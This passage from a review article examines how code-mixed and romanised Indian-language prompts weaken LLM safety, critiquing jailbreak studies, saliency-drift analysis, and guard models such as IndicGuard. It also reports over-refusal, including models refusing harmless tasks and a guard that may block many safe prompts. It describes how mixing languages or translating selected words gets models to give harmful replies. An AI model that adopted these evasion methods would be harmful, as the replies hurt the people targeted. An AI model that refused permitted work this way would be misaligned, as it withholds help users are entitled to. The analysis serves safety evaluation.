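| Phi | 5.4 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 65.3 | 80.0 | 93.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 86.3 |

The generic English rates correspond to 4, 29 and 14 harmful replies out of 74. The mixed rates don't match any whole number of replies out of 74, and the first version does not explain why. Even so, rises of 26 to 69 percentage points are too large to attribute to chance in a set of about this size.

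The culture-specific results are much weaker evidence. The English rates fit 9, 16 and 15 harmful replies out of 20, which suggests that the Hindi set was smaller than the 30 prompts described. With 20 prompts, Llama and Mistral each gave fewer than three extra harmful replies when the languages were mixed, which could easily be chance, while Phi gave about five. It is clearer that Llama and Mistral already gave harmful replies to at least three-quarters of these prompts in English, so mixing could not raise their rates much further.

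The first version also gives two sets of averages for the generic prompts, though they differ too little to matter. In the text, Phi's average rises from 9.46% in English to 69.08%. In the table, it rises from 9.19% to 67.58%, and these figures match the ten rows above them. The average rises for Llama and Mistral are also one to two points larger in the text than in the table. The text may include an eleventh language that the table leaves out. The generic set's 814 prompts are exactly eleven times 74, and Phi's two English averages agree if it gave 9 harmful replies in the missing language.

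Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, could matter more. Native speakers labelled a sample of replies to mixed prompts, and GPT-4o disagreed with their consensus on 16.7% of the Hindi replies and 20.0% of the Bengali ones. Banerjee and colleagues report kappa values of 0.81 and 0.79, but these measure agreement among the human labellers, not between them and GPT-4o. If every Hindi disagreement were a harmless reply that GPT-4o had called harmful, Phi's rate of harmful replies to mixed prompts would fall from 74.2% to about 57%, still more than ten times its English rate. Llama's would fall from 65.3% to about 49%, only 9 points above its English rate. This is the worst case, but it shows that the result for Llama depends more on the judge's accuracy than the result for Phi.

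A yes-or-no judge also has no category for confused replies. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports that around 30% of one small multilingual model's replies to harmful code-mixed prompts were confused. Mistral's Hindi was also unreliable. In one reply that Banerjee and colleagues present as harmful, it translated "vandalizing and damaging" with Hindi verbs that mean "developing" and "impregnating".

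### Is the cause mixing or Hindi?

To measure the effect of mixing, researchers need the same prompts in at least English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. If models fail as often in Hindi as in the mixture, the loss of safety comes from Hindi. If they fail more often in the mixture than in either language alone, mixing adds its own risk. The first version of the Banerjee study includes no Hindi-only prompts, so its Hindi figures cannot show which explanation is right.

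Other results suggest that Hindi alone could account for much of the rise in some models. When Mondal and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B plain, unmixed harmful questions, its rate of harmful replies was about 31 points higher in Indian languages than in English. In the Banerjee study's generic Hindi comparison, the same model's rate rose by 26 points. A rise of this size can therefore occur without mixing, but the studies used different prompts and judges, so the comparison cannot rule out an added effect from mixing.

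*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* compares models in English, Hindi and Hinglish, although it measures truthfulness rather than refusal. Llama 3.1 gave faithful answers 86.4% of the time in English, 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. A Mistral model's rate fell from 60.9% in English to under 1% in Hindi and Hinglish, and Qwen2.5's fell from 81.5% to 3.3% in Hindi and 5.9% in Hinglish. Nearly all of the drop occurred between English and Hindi, and mixing English words into the Hindi made almost no further difference.

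Mixing even helps on some tasks, including the factual questions that Mazumder and colleagues tested and, according to *A Two-Way Street*, reasoning. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) tests for social bias and finds that open models showed less stereotyping in Hinglish than in single languages. The test measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text, and the suggested explanation is that the models were trained on little Hinglish. A model that has not learned the stereotypes in Hinglish may still give harmful replies in it.

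The best evidence that mixing has a separate effect comes from German. In the Banerjee study, Phi's attack success rate rose from 8.1% in English to 84.3% in mixed German and English, the highest rate for any generic set. Mistral's rose from 18.9% to 69.6%, and Llama's from 16.2% to 57.5%. German uses Latin letters and is well represented in training data, so poor command of the language is unlikely to explain these rises. The results also count against Banerjee and colleagues' suggestion that languages distant from English suffer most, since German is close to English and Phi's smallest rises were in Chinese and Korean.

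However, Banerjee and colleagues compared English questions and answers with mixed questions and answers, so the language of the answer changed along with the prompt. In a later experiment, they describe asking for a mixed answer. If they also did so in the main test, the extra instruction may have made the models more likely to comply. Small models rarely write mixed answers by default. Das and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B switched to English more than 98% of the time when given romanised mixed prompts.

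*SpeechJBB* (2026), a test with spoken prompts, found that mixing English with another language had little effect on refusals. It compares harmful requests spoken in a single language, English or otherwise, with requests that switch between languages. When English was part of the mix, the average refusal rate fell from 81.54% to 79.32%, and attack success rose from 16.39% to 17.01%. Mixing two languages other than English had a much larger effect. The paper concludes that English makes the models' behaviour more stable, probably because it dominates their training data. If this carries over to text, a Hinglish prompt should be less risky than one that mixes Hindi with Tamil.

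Studies of more extreme mixing are weak evidence about everyday Hinglish. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a study by Yoo and colleagues, prompts combining up to ten languages produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts. Some attack papers also alter the spelling of words, according to the survey *Code Mixologist* (2026), so their results don't measure the effect of mixing alone.

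### Saliency drift

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they give less weight to words that signal harm when those words appear in a mixed sentence. To measure this, they developed a method called saliency drift attribution, where "saliency" means how much a word in the prompt influences the reply.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Score each word's influence on the reply. One way to do this, called integrated gradients, moves gradually from a blank input to the real prompt and adds up how much each word contributes to the output along the way.
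2. Rank the words, with 1 for the most influential.
3. Take the inverse of each rank, so that the top word gets 1, the second gets 1/2 and the third gets 1/3. This puts long and short sentences on the same scale.
4. Subtract each word's inverse rank in the mixed prompt from its inverse rank in the English prompt. A positive result means that the word lost influence.

The table applies the last three steps to the bicycle sentence, with invented ranks.

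| Word | Rank in English | Rank in mixed text | Inverse ranks | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing / *gayab* | 1 | 4 | 1.00 and 0.25 | +0.75 |
| bicycle | 2 | 1 | 0.50 and 1.00 | −0.50 |
| red | 3 | 2 | 0.33 and 0.50 | −0.17 |
| my / *meri* | 4 | 3 | 0.25 and 0.33 | −0.08 |
| is / *hai* | 5 | 5 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 |

The word for "missing" has lost most of its influence, so a model with these ranks might reply about red bicycles without addressing the loss. Banerjee and colleagues draw word clouds by adding a constant that makes the lowest drift zero. Here the constant is 0.50, which gives "missing" a size of 1.25 and "bicycle" a size of 0.

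Inverse ranks give the most weight to changes near the top. Falling from first to second place lowers the inverse rank by 0.50, while falling from fifth to tenth lowers it by only 0.10. The tokeniser can also affect the result. If it splits *gayab* into three fragments, each fragment may rank lower than the whole English word did, even if their combined influence is the same.

In a real example from Mistral, the question concerned immigrants and damage to historical sites. The influence score of the word for damage fell from 0.92 in English to 0.33 as the Hindi *nuksan*. "Immigrants" fell from 0.87 to 0.41 and "deface" from 0.79 to 0.28, although both words stayed in English, so translating the harmful words cannot be the only cause of the loss. However, the paper's text gives the English score of 0.79 for "waste", while its table gives it for "deface", so the two prompts may not be exact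 equivalents.

Across the generic prompts, loaded words such as "parasites" had less influence in the mixed version than in the English one when only the mixed version drew a harmful reply. Their influence changed little when both replies were harmful or both were harmless. Very few prompts drew a harmful reply only in English, so Banerjee and colleagues left them out.

Banerjee and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the loss of influence causes the harmful replies, but the reverse is also possible, because the method measures each word's influence on the reply the model actually wrote. When a model refuses a question because of its prejudiced wording, those words naturally have a strong influence on the refusal. When it answers the question, other words may matter more. Drift would then appear whenever the model switched from refusing to answering, whatever the reason, and there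 would be little drift when both replies were of the same kind, which is what they found.

A stronger test would hold the reply constant, for example by measuring how much each word affects the probability of the same refusal in both versions of the prompt. Researchers could also restore the lost influence inside the model and see whether it refuses again. Without such a test, saliency drift shows only that harmful replies correlate with weaker influence from loaded words.

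### Replacing selected words

Banerjee and colleagues made code-mixed prompts from English questions. They measured each word's contribution to a question's toxicity by subtracting the question's toxicity score without that word from its full score. They then translated the most toxic words into one of the ten languages, left the rest in English, and asked for a mixed-language answer. The table shows Mistral's attack success rates for two languages, with the rates for the unaltered English questions added from the main results.

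| Prompt | Bengali % | Spanish % |
|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 20 | 19 |
| Most toxic word translated | 28 | 51 |
| Two most toxic words translated | 18 | 39 |
| Fully mixed question | 64 | 76 |

Writing only the most toxic words in another language was much less effective than mixing languages throughout the question. In Bengali, the rate stayed close to the English rate. This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that models fail because they no longer recognise the harmful words.

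Banerjee and colleagues then translated words of low to moderate toxicity, such as "fear", and left the most toxic ones in English. The attack success rate against Mistral averaged 64 to 65% across the ten languages, compared with 72% for fully mixed questions and 18% for English ones. They conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves.

Testing both kinds of word is a strength of the design. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* describes another study, in 18 languages, that translated only the words separating a harmful prompt from a harmless one and never tried translating the other words instead. But the effect reported for the milder words is suspiciously large, since it is hard to see why translating a single ordinary word would raise harmful replies from 18% to about 64%. Translating up to four more hardly changed the rate.

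A simpler explanation is that the request for a mixed answer could have caused most of the rise by itself, since it accompanied every altered question but not the English baseline. If so, translating the toxic words may have lowered the rate by making the question milder. In a published Bengali example, "psychopaths" was translated as *pagol*, an everyday word for "mad", and the model answered a question about mad people. Asking for a mixed answer to the unchanged English question would test the effect of the request alone.

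### Social media text and translation as a repair

Banerjee and colleagues also tested real social media text and found the effect there too. This matters because generated sentences can mix the languages in ways no speaker would, and a model might fail on them for that reason alone. Social media posts differ from requests to an assistant, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

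They also tried translating mixed prompts before the model answered them, which recovered about 80% of the lost safety. The lost safety is the difference between the attack success rates for mixed and English prompts, so the outcome depends on how safe the model was in English. If the 80% figure applied equally to each model's generic Hindi results, the rates would change as follows.

| Model | English % | Mixed % | Mixed, after 80% recovery % |
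|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 5.4 | 74.2 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 65.3 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 73.1 | 30 |

Translating prompts into English would help Phi a lot, but Llama would still give harmful replies to more than two in five prompts, as it already does in English. For culture-specific prompts, Llama's harmful reply rate would be 80% even if translation fully restored its English behaviour. Developers would also have to improve Llama's replies in English on caste and similar subjects.

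*Going PLACES* (2026) offers some independent support for translating first. Its mixed prompts came from participants trying to get image generators to produce unsafe pictures. The researchers ran each prompt through two safety filters, once as written and once with the non-English parts translated into English. Some prompts passed as written but were flagged after translation. In one set of results, these made up about 25% of all the prompts flagged in English.

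Translation removes the Hindi, the mixing and the romanised spelling all at once, so its success does not show which of them makes models fail on mixed text. It also adds a step to every message, and a translator can soften a harmful request or make a harmless one sound worse. Attack success rates do not measure whether translation makes models refuse ordinary questions more often. Hazarika and colleagues repaired an investment assistant in the same way, and their work suggests that translation can preserve usefulness in at least one financial setting.

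### Larger and newer models

Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's comparison, which did not deliberately mix languages, Mistral 7B was one of the two least safe models, and newer models were far safer. A model that seldom fails in Hindi may also seldom fail in Hinglish, but this has to be tested separately.

The closest evidence on newer models measures whether they recognise harm, rather than whether they refuse to help with it. Das and colleagues tested several models on romanised mixed instructions, including Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from 2026. Most models scored below 50% at identifying toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B and other small models were among those tested, so this result does not show that the strongest models did badly. A model that mislabels toxic text may also still refuse a harmful request. Neither this work nor *SpeechJBB* repeats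 the Hindi refusal test on large text models, so the rises of 26 to 69 points still come from only three small models.

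## Refusals and harm detection in romanised text

Romanising a sentence does not change its words, but it may affect whether a model recognises it as harmful. The Hinglish tests could not isolate this effect, and studies that compare scripts disagree about its direction. When text was romanised, a measure of safety failures fell by almost half in the largest study, but models missed more harm in several smaller ones. Much of the disagreement comes from what the largest study counted as a failure.

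### Lower failure rates in IndicJR

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in the same 12 languages as *IndicSafe*. The study used software to convert native-script prompts into Latin letters, and also made a mixed-script version that combines native-script and romanised lines. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and the study's main measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse. The average rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanised text and 0.488 in mixed script. The rate was lower in romanised text than in native script for every language, with the largest drop in Urdu (from 0.800 to 0.369) and the smallest in Tamil (from 0.679 to 0.448). Models differed much more than languages did.

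| Model | Change, romanised | Change, mixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.636 | −0.483 |
| Command A | −0.591 | −0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.534 | −0.381 |
| GPT-4o | −0.092 | −0.161 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| Sarvam 1 Base | −0.001 | +0.027 |

These falls do not show that romanised text is safer, because the tasks in the prompts were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri based the tasks on Wikipedia text and surrounded them with the kind of instructions that attackers use. One published example uses an Odia passage explaining that a door helps keep a house secure. The model agreed to do the task, giving the irrelevant reason that the passage described geography and population, and the study counted this as a successful jailbreak. A model that follows such instructions for a harmless task might also follow them for a harmful one, but the study did not test this.

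The required answer format also affected the results. Models had to state whether they would refuse, comply or abstain, and give a reason. In this format, GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain harmless tasks and Llama 3.3 70B refused 91.7%. When models could answer freely, neither of the two refused any, and every model carried out at least 93% of the harmless tasks that came with adversarial instructions. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared scripts only in the restricted format, so the lower jailbreak success rate for romanised text may reflect more over-refusal. In a sample of replies they checked by hand, some refusals wrongly told users they had not supplied any text. A model that cannot read a romanised passage could respond the same way, which would lower the jailbreak success rate.

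It is also unclear which answers the jailbreak success rate includes. Sarvam 1 Base had a rate of 95.9%, but it gave a validly formatted answer to only 18.6% of the tasks with adversarial instructions and abstained on 84.9% of prompts overall. These cannot all be shares of the same prompts, so the rate probably leaves out answers without a usable decision. If romanisation produced more unusable answers, the native-script and romanised rates would cover different sets of prompts. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are also inconsistent, with a rate of 97.8% in one set of results and 45% in another.

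Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that the software spells words more consistently than people do. Their mixed-script prompts combine whole lines in different scripts, which is very different from mixing Hindi and English words in a sentence.

### The harmful prompts and Sarvam 1

*IndicJR* also has a smaller set of plainly harmful requests about chemical hazards, biological hazards and unauthorised access, with 1,800 in the restricted format and 60 that allow a free answer. In the restricted format, ten of the twelve models had at most 2.1% of their replies flagged as unsafe, compared with 12.0% for Qwen1.5 and 39.3% for Sarvam 1 Base. The flags came from a list of unsafe words, which could flag a refusal that repeated a dangerous term and miss a dangerous reply that used other words.

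When models could answer freely, 12% to 21% of replies contained no recognisable refusal. Each model received only five prompts in each of the twelve languages, so this is about 7 to 13 replies per model. Most models' replies also contained no unsafe words, so the missing refusals do not show that the models gave useful help.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe a dangerous request in Odia that several models answered in native script but often refused in romanised form. This single example does not establish a general pattern, and they published no comparison of the harmful requests by script.

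Sarvam 1 Base is hard to compare with the other models because it has had only pre-training. Given a harmful prompt, it may continue the text and repeat its unsafe words. Its poor results therefore do not support Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's conclusion that training on Indian languages fails to make a model safer. A fairer comparison would use a chat model such as Sarvam-M. Romanisation barely changed the base model's jailbreak success rate, but too few of its answers were valid for this to be evidence of robustness.

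### Harm that models miss

Romanisation can have the opposite effect when the requests themselves are harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines whether models with access to software tools accept harmful requests. To check the effect of script, the researchers converted Hindi and Chinese requests into Latin letters without changing the content, and the models accepted more of them. The Hindi conversion used a strict scheme called ITRANS, in which the balance question becomes *mere khAte meM kitane paise haiM*. Few people type like this, but *IndicJR* also used machine-made romanisation, so artificial spelling alone is unlikely to explain why the two papers found opposite effects.

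*BanglaShield* (2026) also compares Bengali script with romanised text, but on a different task: six models classified prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. They labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts "safe" in Bengali script and 63.4% in romanised text. Command A+ was the most affected, labelling 87.8% of the romanised unsafe prompts "safe". The similarly named Command A had one of the largest apparent improvements in *IndicJR*. The models and tests differ, but the contrast shows how much results depend on whether a study measures willingness to do harmless work or recognition of harm.

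The models in *BanglaShield* mostly erred by treating harmful text as harmless, and romanisation made this worse. In Bengali script, they wrongly marked only 0.8% of safe prompts as unsafe.

*Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on prompts in English, mixed Urdu and English, and Urdu in Latin letters. The prompts covered passive suicidal ideation, psychological distress, threats, and coercion or emotional manipulation. Detection was worse in the mixed and romanised prompts than in English. It fell most for passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. People may express such a wish without any obvious warning word, so a model has to understand the whole sentence. Models with instruction training or stronger reasoning did better.

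In these cases, the danger is that a model fails to notice that someone needs help, which a test of refusals would not measure. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of script, because it has no prompts in Urdu's own script, where models might have missed the same signs.

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original Urdu and then in the models' own English translations. In contrast to the findings of other studies, labels changed least for Roman Urdu and for mixed Urdu and English. Across all the datasets, the share of posts that a model labelled harmful only in translation ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

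A stable label is not necessarily correct, because a model that misreads an abusive post may translate it as harmless and label both versions "normal". Each form of Urdu also came from a different dataset, and the researchers converted the mixed one's emotion labels into harm labels. Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it is much weaker evidence than *BanglaShield*'s comparison of the two scripts.

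### Toxicity in Indi-RomCoM

Das and colleagues tested 19 models on seven tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment and toxicity. They took 100 examples for each task and rewrote each one in their four languages at all three levels of mixing. At the lightest level, they replaced only task-specific terms and kept English sentence structure. At the heaviest, they also replaced grammatical words and whole phrases. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks for five of the models.

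| Model | English % | 25% mixing | 50% mixing | 75% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 19.7 |

For all five, more than half of the loss occurred at the lightest level of mixing. For most models, the extra loss between the lightest and heaviest levels was small, although Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases. Three other models (Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 9B) have identical figures in every column, which suggests a copying error.

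The toxicity scores, mostly below 50%, were among the lowest for any task. Das and colleagues conclude that models trained on English safety data struggle to detect harm in mixed text. That may be true, but it does not fully explain scores this low. Das and colleagues describe the test as balanced between toxic and harmless text, so a model that gave every text the same label would score 50%. A model could score lower only by making errors on both kinds of text or by giving answers that the scoring could not use.

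The paper's appendix states that the 100 examples came from a collection of toxic prompts. If none were harmless, a score below 50% would mean that a model missed more than half of the toxic text. The appendix also states that only the expected label and explanation were code-mixed, not the toxic text, but the example in the main paper is an insult in Hinglish. If the toxic text was left in its original form, the low scores are weak evidence of how well models recognise harm in romanised mixed text. The models could have struggled with mixed instructions or with writing the expected answer.

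### Understanding a message and acting on it

A model might miss harm in romanised text because it doesn't understand the words, or because it understands them but makes a worse decision. Khullar and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their test of medical urgency. They had a Qwen model write out its reasoning on romanised messages, and a judge model checked whether the reasoning showed adequate understanding. On the prompts translated from English, the judge found adequate understanding in 91.8% of the errors in Hindi and 82.0% in Punjabi, but only 30.9% in Telugu and 30.5% in Kannada. Most Hindi errors were therefore bad decisions about messages the model seemed to understand, while most Telugu and Kannada errors began with a failure to understand.

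On prompts that the model understood in both scripts, its combined accuracy score was 74.8% in native script, almost the same as in English, but 70.9% in romanised text. Failure to understand the words evidently does not explain this difference.

Models were also more hesitant with romanised messages. In the real WhatsApp messages, four of the strongest models asked for more information in 25.2% of non-emergencies written in romanised text, compared with 12.8% in native script. They recognised a similar share of emergencies in both, at 65.4% in romanised text and 66.8% in native script. Different people wrote the romanised and native-script messages, so content may explain some of the difference in hesitation. In a refusal test, this hesitation could look like greater caution.

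Converting the romanised messages back into native script removed most of the loss. GPT-4o's combined score rose from 75.9% to 80.1%, and a larger Qwen model's rose from 70.5% to 78.0%, about the same as on messages originally in native script. However, a prompt that made GPT-4o convert every message and then reason step by step reduced its recall of emergencies in romanised text from 64.3% to 51.7%. Recall rose to 69.3% when Khullar and colleagues used this second step only for messages the model had first classified as too vague, which suggests that the extra processing is most useful when a model's first classification is uncertain.

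### How a tokeniser splits romanised words

Many tokenisers start with single characters and join pairs that were common in the text used to build them. Suppose a tokeniser built mostly from English has learned four joins, which it applies in the order *a+t*, *at+e*, *k+h* and *a+y*. The table applies these invented rules to three spellings of *khate*, the word for "account" in the balance question.

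| Spelling | After *a+t* | After *at+e* | After *k+h* | After *a+y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *khate* | k, h, at, e | k, h, ate | kh, ate | kh, ate |
| *khaate* | k, h, a, at, e | k, h, a, ate | kh, a, ate | kh, a, ate |
| *khatay* | k, h, at, a, y | k, h, at, a, y | kh, at, a, y | kh, at, ay |

A Hindi speaker would recognise the same word each time, but the model receives three different sequences that share only *kh* and has to learn that they mean the same thing. One of the fragments, *ate*, is also an unrelated English word. Whole Hindi words can look English too. In *hum ghar par the* ("we were at home"), *the* means "were", but the tokeniser gives it the same token as the English article, so the model has to infer the meaning from context.

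Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link the changes in *IndicJR* to tokenisation. The strongest correlations they cite are with the share of Latin letters (0.31) and the number of bytes per character (−0.32). A basic Latin letter takes up one byte and a Devanagari character three, so both measures mainly show which script the text uses. Tokens per character, which measures fragmentation directly, had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the change in romanised text.

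Judging by the squared correlations, a straight-line relationship accounts for about 10% of the variation for the share of Latin letters and less than 1% for tokens per character. The correlation with the share of Latin letters is also positive, which fits poorly with the theory that Latin letters lower the jailbreak success rate, because the rate tended to fall less where the text contained more of them.

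Other results also suggest that fragmentation is not the main cause. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, bytes per character did not predict how readily models accepted harmful requests across seven languages. Igbo uses Latin letters and takes about as many bytes per character as English, but it had one of the largest gaps. Another paper co-written by Saima Rafi found that a fixed number of tokens holds more characters of Roman Urdu than of Urdu in its own script. Roman Urdu is therefore less fragmented by that measure, but models still detected harm in it poorly. Inconsistent spelling and a lack of romanised examples in safety training are more plausible causes, although none of these studies tests them directly.

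### Replies in the wrong script or language

A model can detect a danger and still fail to produce a warning the user can read. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The table shows how many of the 142 answers in each language were unusable because they were blank, copied from the English, partly in another script or stuck repeating the same text.

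| Model | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Gemini's main problem was switching to other scripts. It did this in 24 of the Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs, and once inserted a Russian word. Qwen usually returned the English unchanged. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely made either error, so neither is inevitable. However, the models were rewriting existing answers, and they may behave differently when they answer a user's question.

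These failures matter for safety warnings because someone who speaks Telugu but reads only Latin letters could not read a warning in Telugu script, and someone with little English might misunderstand one in English. Automatic checks can miss these failures. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with the English original, so a common measure of similarity in meaning gave Qwen's unchanged English answers a perfect score. Native speakers also found some of Gemini's answers too formal for ordinary conversation, but each language had only one rater.

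Models reply in English much more often when the user's message mixes languages. Das and colleagues told models to reply in the same language and script as the input, but Claude Opus 4.6 still replied mainly in English 31.4% of the time at the lightest level of mixing and 40.6% at the heaviest. The rates were 39.2% and 50.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 22.4% and 29.1% for Sarvam-30B. All three models replied in English more often when the message contained less English, though an English reply to a lightly mixed message may be clear. In pilot tests without the instruction to match the user's language, every model defaulted to English.

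Cohere Labs found confused replies in its safety tests, including some in the wrong language and some that treated the prompt as a translation exercise. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some of the refusals they checked were in English although the prompt was in an Indian language. A test that records only whether the model refused would count the English replies as refusals even if the user could not understand them.

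## Guard models trained on Indian languages

When the main model fails to refuse a harmful request, a separate guard model can still stop the harm. Guard models are usually much smaller than the main models they protect. Developers can place one before the main model, after it, or both.

An input guard reads the user's message before the main model does. The one described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) labels the message safe or unsafe and names the policy it may break. The application then decides whether to block the message, pass it on, or send it to a human reviewer. An input guard doesn't check the reply, so it can't help when an innocent question about pesticides leads the main model into dangerous detail. An output guard can catch this because it checks the reply itself. The one described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) scores a reply while the main model is still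 writing it and can cut it off partway. If the main model refuses and then helps anyway, the paper counts the reply as unsafe from the point where the help begins.

If a model helps with 30% of harmful requests and a guard misses 20% of them, 6% get through if the two fail independently. The share may well be higher, because they may fail on the same requests: wording that hides the harm from one model can hide it from another.

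### IndicGuard

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) present a guard model for ten Indian languages and English. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, to label the prompt and any reply, and to list the categories of harm involved.

Their data comes from a dataset that NVIDIA made for an earlier guard, CultureGuard. It includes generic examples, which cover harms such as violence and self-harm; culture-adaptive examples, which concern religion, caste and social identity; and jailbreaks. Translating these with Google Translate produced about 25,000 training examples and 1,964 test examples per language. The culture-adaptive examples were originally in Hindi, so even the Tamil examples of local harms are translated from Hindi.

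*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) adapted its Hindi examples from English ones. A language model rewrote the English examples for an Indian setting, changing names, festivals and the targets of jokes, and Google Translate then translated them into Hindi. The model left some examples unchanged or made only superficial changes.

The table shows F1 scores on IndicGuard's full test set. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.

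| Language | IndicGuard, prompts | IndicGuard, replies | CultureGuard, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 89.4 | 86.0 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 89.0 | 83.1 |
| Gujarati | 88.6 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Marathi | 88.6 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Telugu | 88.1 | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| Punjabi | 88.0 | 88.4 | 80.5 |
| Kannada | 88.0 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 88.6 | 82.5 |
| Urdu | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.2 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 88.4 | 78.9 |
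| Tamil | 87.2 | 88.2 | 81.8 |

IndicGuard's scores barely varied between languages. It did best on jailbreak replies, averaging 93.6, and worst on culture-adaptive replies, at 82.5. In six languages not in its training data, its prompt scores ranged from 75.3 in Konkani to 83.9 in Nepali.

CultureGuard was at a disadvantage because Hindi was the only Indian language in its training data. Bramhecha and colleagues report an average lead of about 5.6 points for IndicGuard, but some of their CultureGuard figures look wrong. In every language, CultureGuard's reply score on the full test set is identical to its score with the jailbreak examples left out. In five languages, its prompt score on the full set is lower than its score on any of the three parts. The scores on the separate parts are more believable, and on these IndicGuard leads across all languages by 3.3 to 5.0 points on prompts and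 1.8 to 3.4 points on replies.

IndicGuard's training and test examples also come from the same dataset and the same translator, which usually raises a guard's scores. Joshi and colleagues saw this effect when they compared CultureGuard with the guard from *PolyGuard* (2025), which covers 17 languages, including Hindi. CultureGuard scored 5.1 points higher on replies from its own dataset, while PolyGuard scored 5.4 points higher on prompts from its own.

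### Leaving out culture-specific and jailbreak data

The main figures that Bramhecha and colleagues present as an ablation are the finished model's scores on different parts of the test set: 86.7 on generic prompts, 86.5 with culture-adaptive prompts added, and 88.0 with jailbreak prompts added as well. An ablation would instead retrain the model without part of its data to find out what that part contributes. The rise to 88.0 reflects easier test questions, not better training data.

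The paper's appendix does include models with different training data. The table shows their average F1 over the eleven languages.

| Training data | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Generic only | 85.8 | 84.4 |
| Generic and culture-adaptive | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| Generic, culture-adaptive and jailbreak | 84.6 | 83.4 |

The extra data did not improve results here, and models trained on one language at a time show much the same pattern. It is unclear whether all the models were evaluated on the same test. The full model scores 84.6 on prompts in the appendix but 88.0 in the main results, and the difference is not explained. The claim that each kind of data improves the guard is therefore unsupported, but these figures are too uncertain to show that the extra data does harm.

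In CultureGuard's ablation, cultural adaptation raised the average score over eight tests from 81.7 to 82.8, jailbreak data raised it to 83.1, and filtering out poor translations raised it to 84.2. These gains are small and are averaged over nine languages.

### The 0.00% over-refusal result

XSTest is an English test that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard refused 0.00% of the safe prompts and 58.57% of the unsafe ones. They report no XSTest results in any Indian language.

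The 0.00% result means little even for English, because it appears to rest on a single prompt. Overall accuracy was 58.67%, which is possible only if nearly every prompt counted as unsafe. The published percentages fit exactly if 449 of 450 prompts counted as unsafe and one as safe. Refusing 263 of the 449 unsafe prompts gives 58.57%, and adding the safe prompt gives 264 correct out of 450, or 58.67%.

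The standard XSTest set has 450 prompts, of which 250 are safe and 200 are unsafe. If Bramhecha and colleagues used that set, their scoring treated nearly all the safe prompts as unsafe. In that case, at least 63 of the 263 refusals were of safe prompts, an over-refusal rate of at least 25% of the safe prompts.

### Other guards tested on Indian languages

For *UnityAI-Guard*, Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) collected text in Indian languages instead of translating English data. They trained classifiers to label it toxic or neutral in seven languages, and two native speakers per language checked the 5,000 test examples. The largest model's F1 was 99.2 in Gujarati and ranged from 78.6 (Tamil) to 89.2 (Marathi) in the other six languages. Such a high Gujarati score suggests that something superficial separates toxic from neutral text in that language. One possible cause is the team's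 rule that any text containing certain terms counts as toxic, since a model can learn a list of terms without understanding the text. The texts also come from news channels and web searches, so the scores are little evidence of how well the classifiers would handle politely worded requests for help with a crime.

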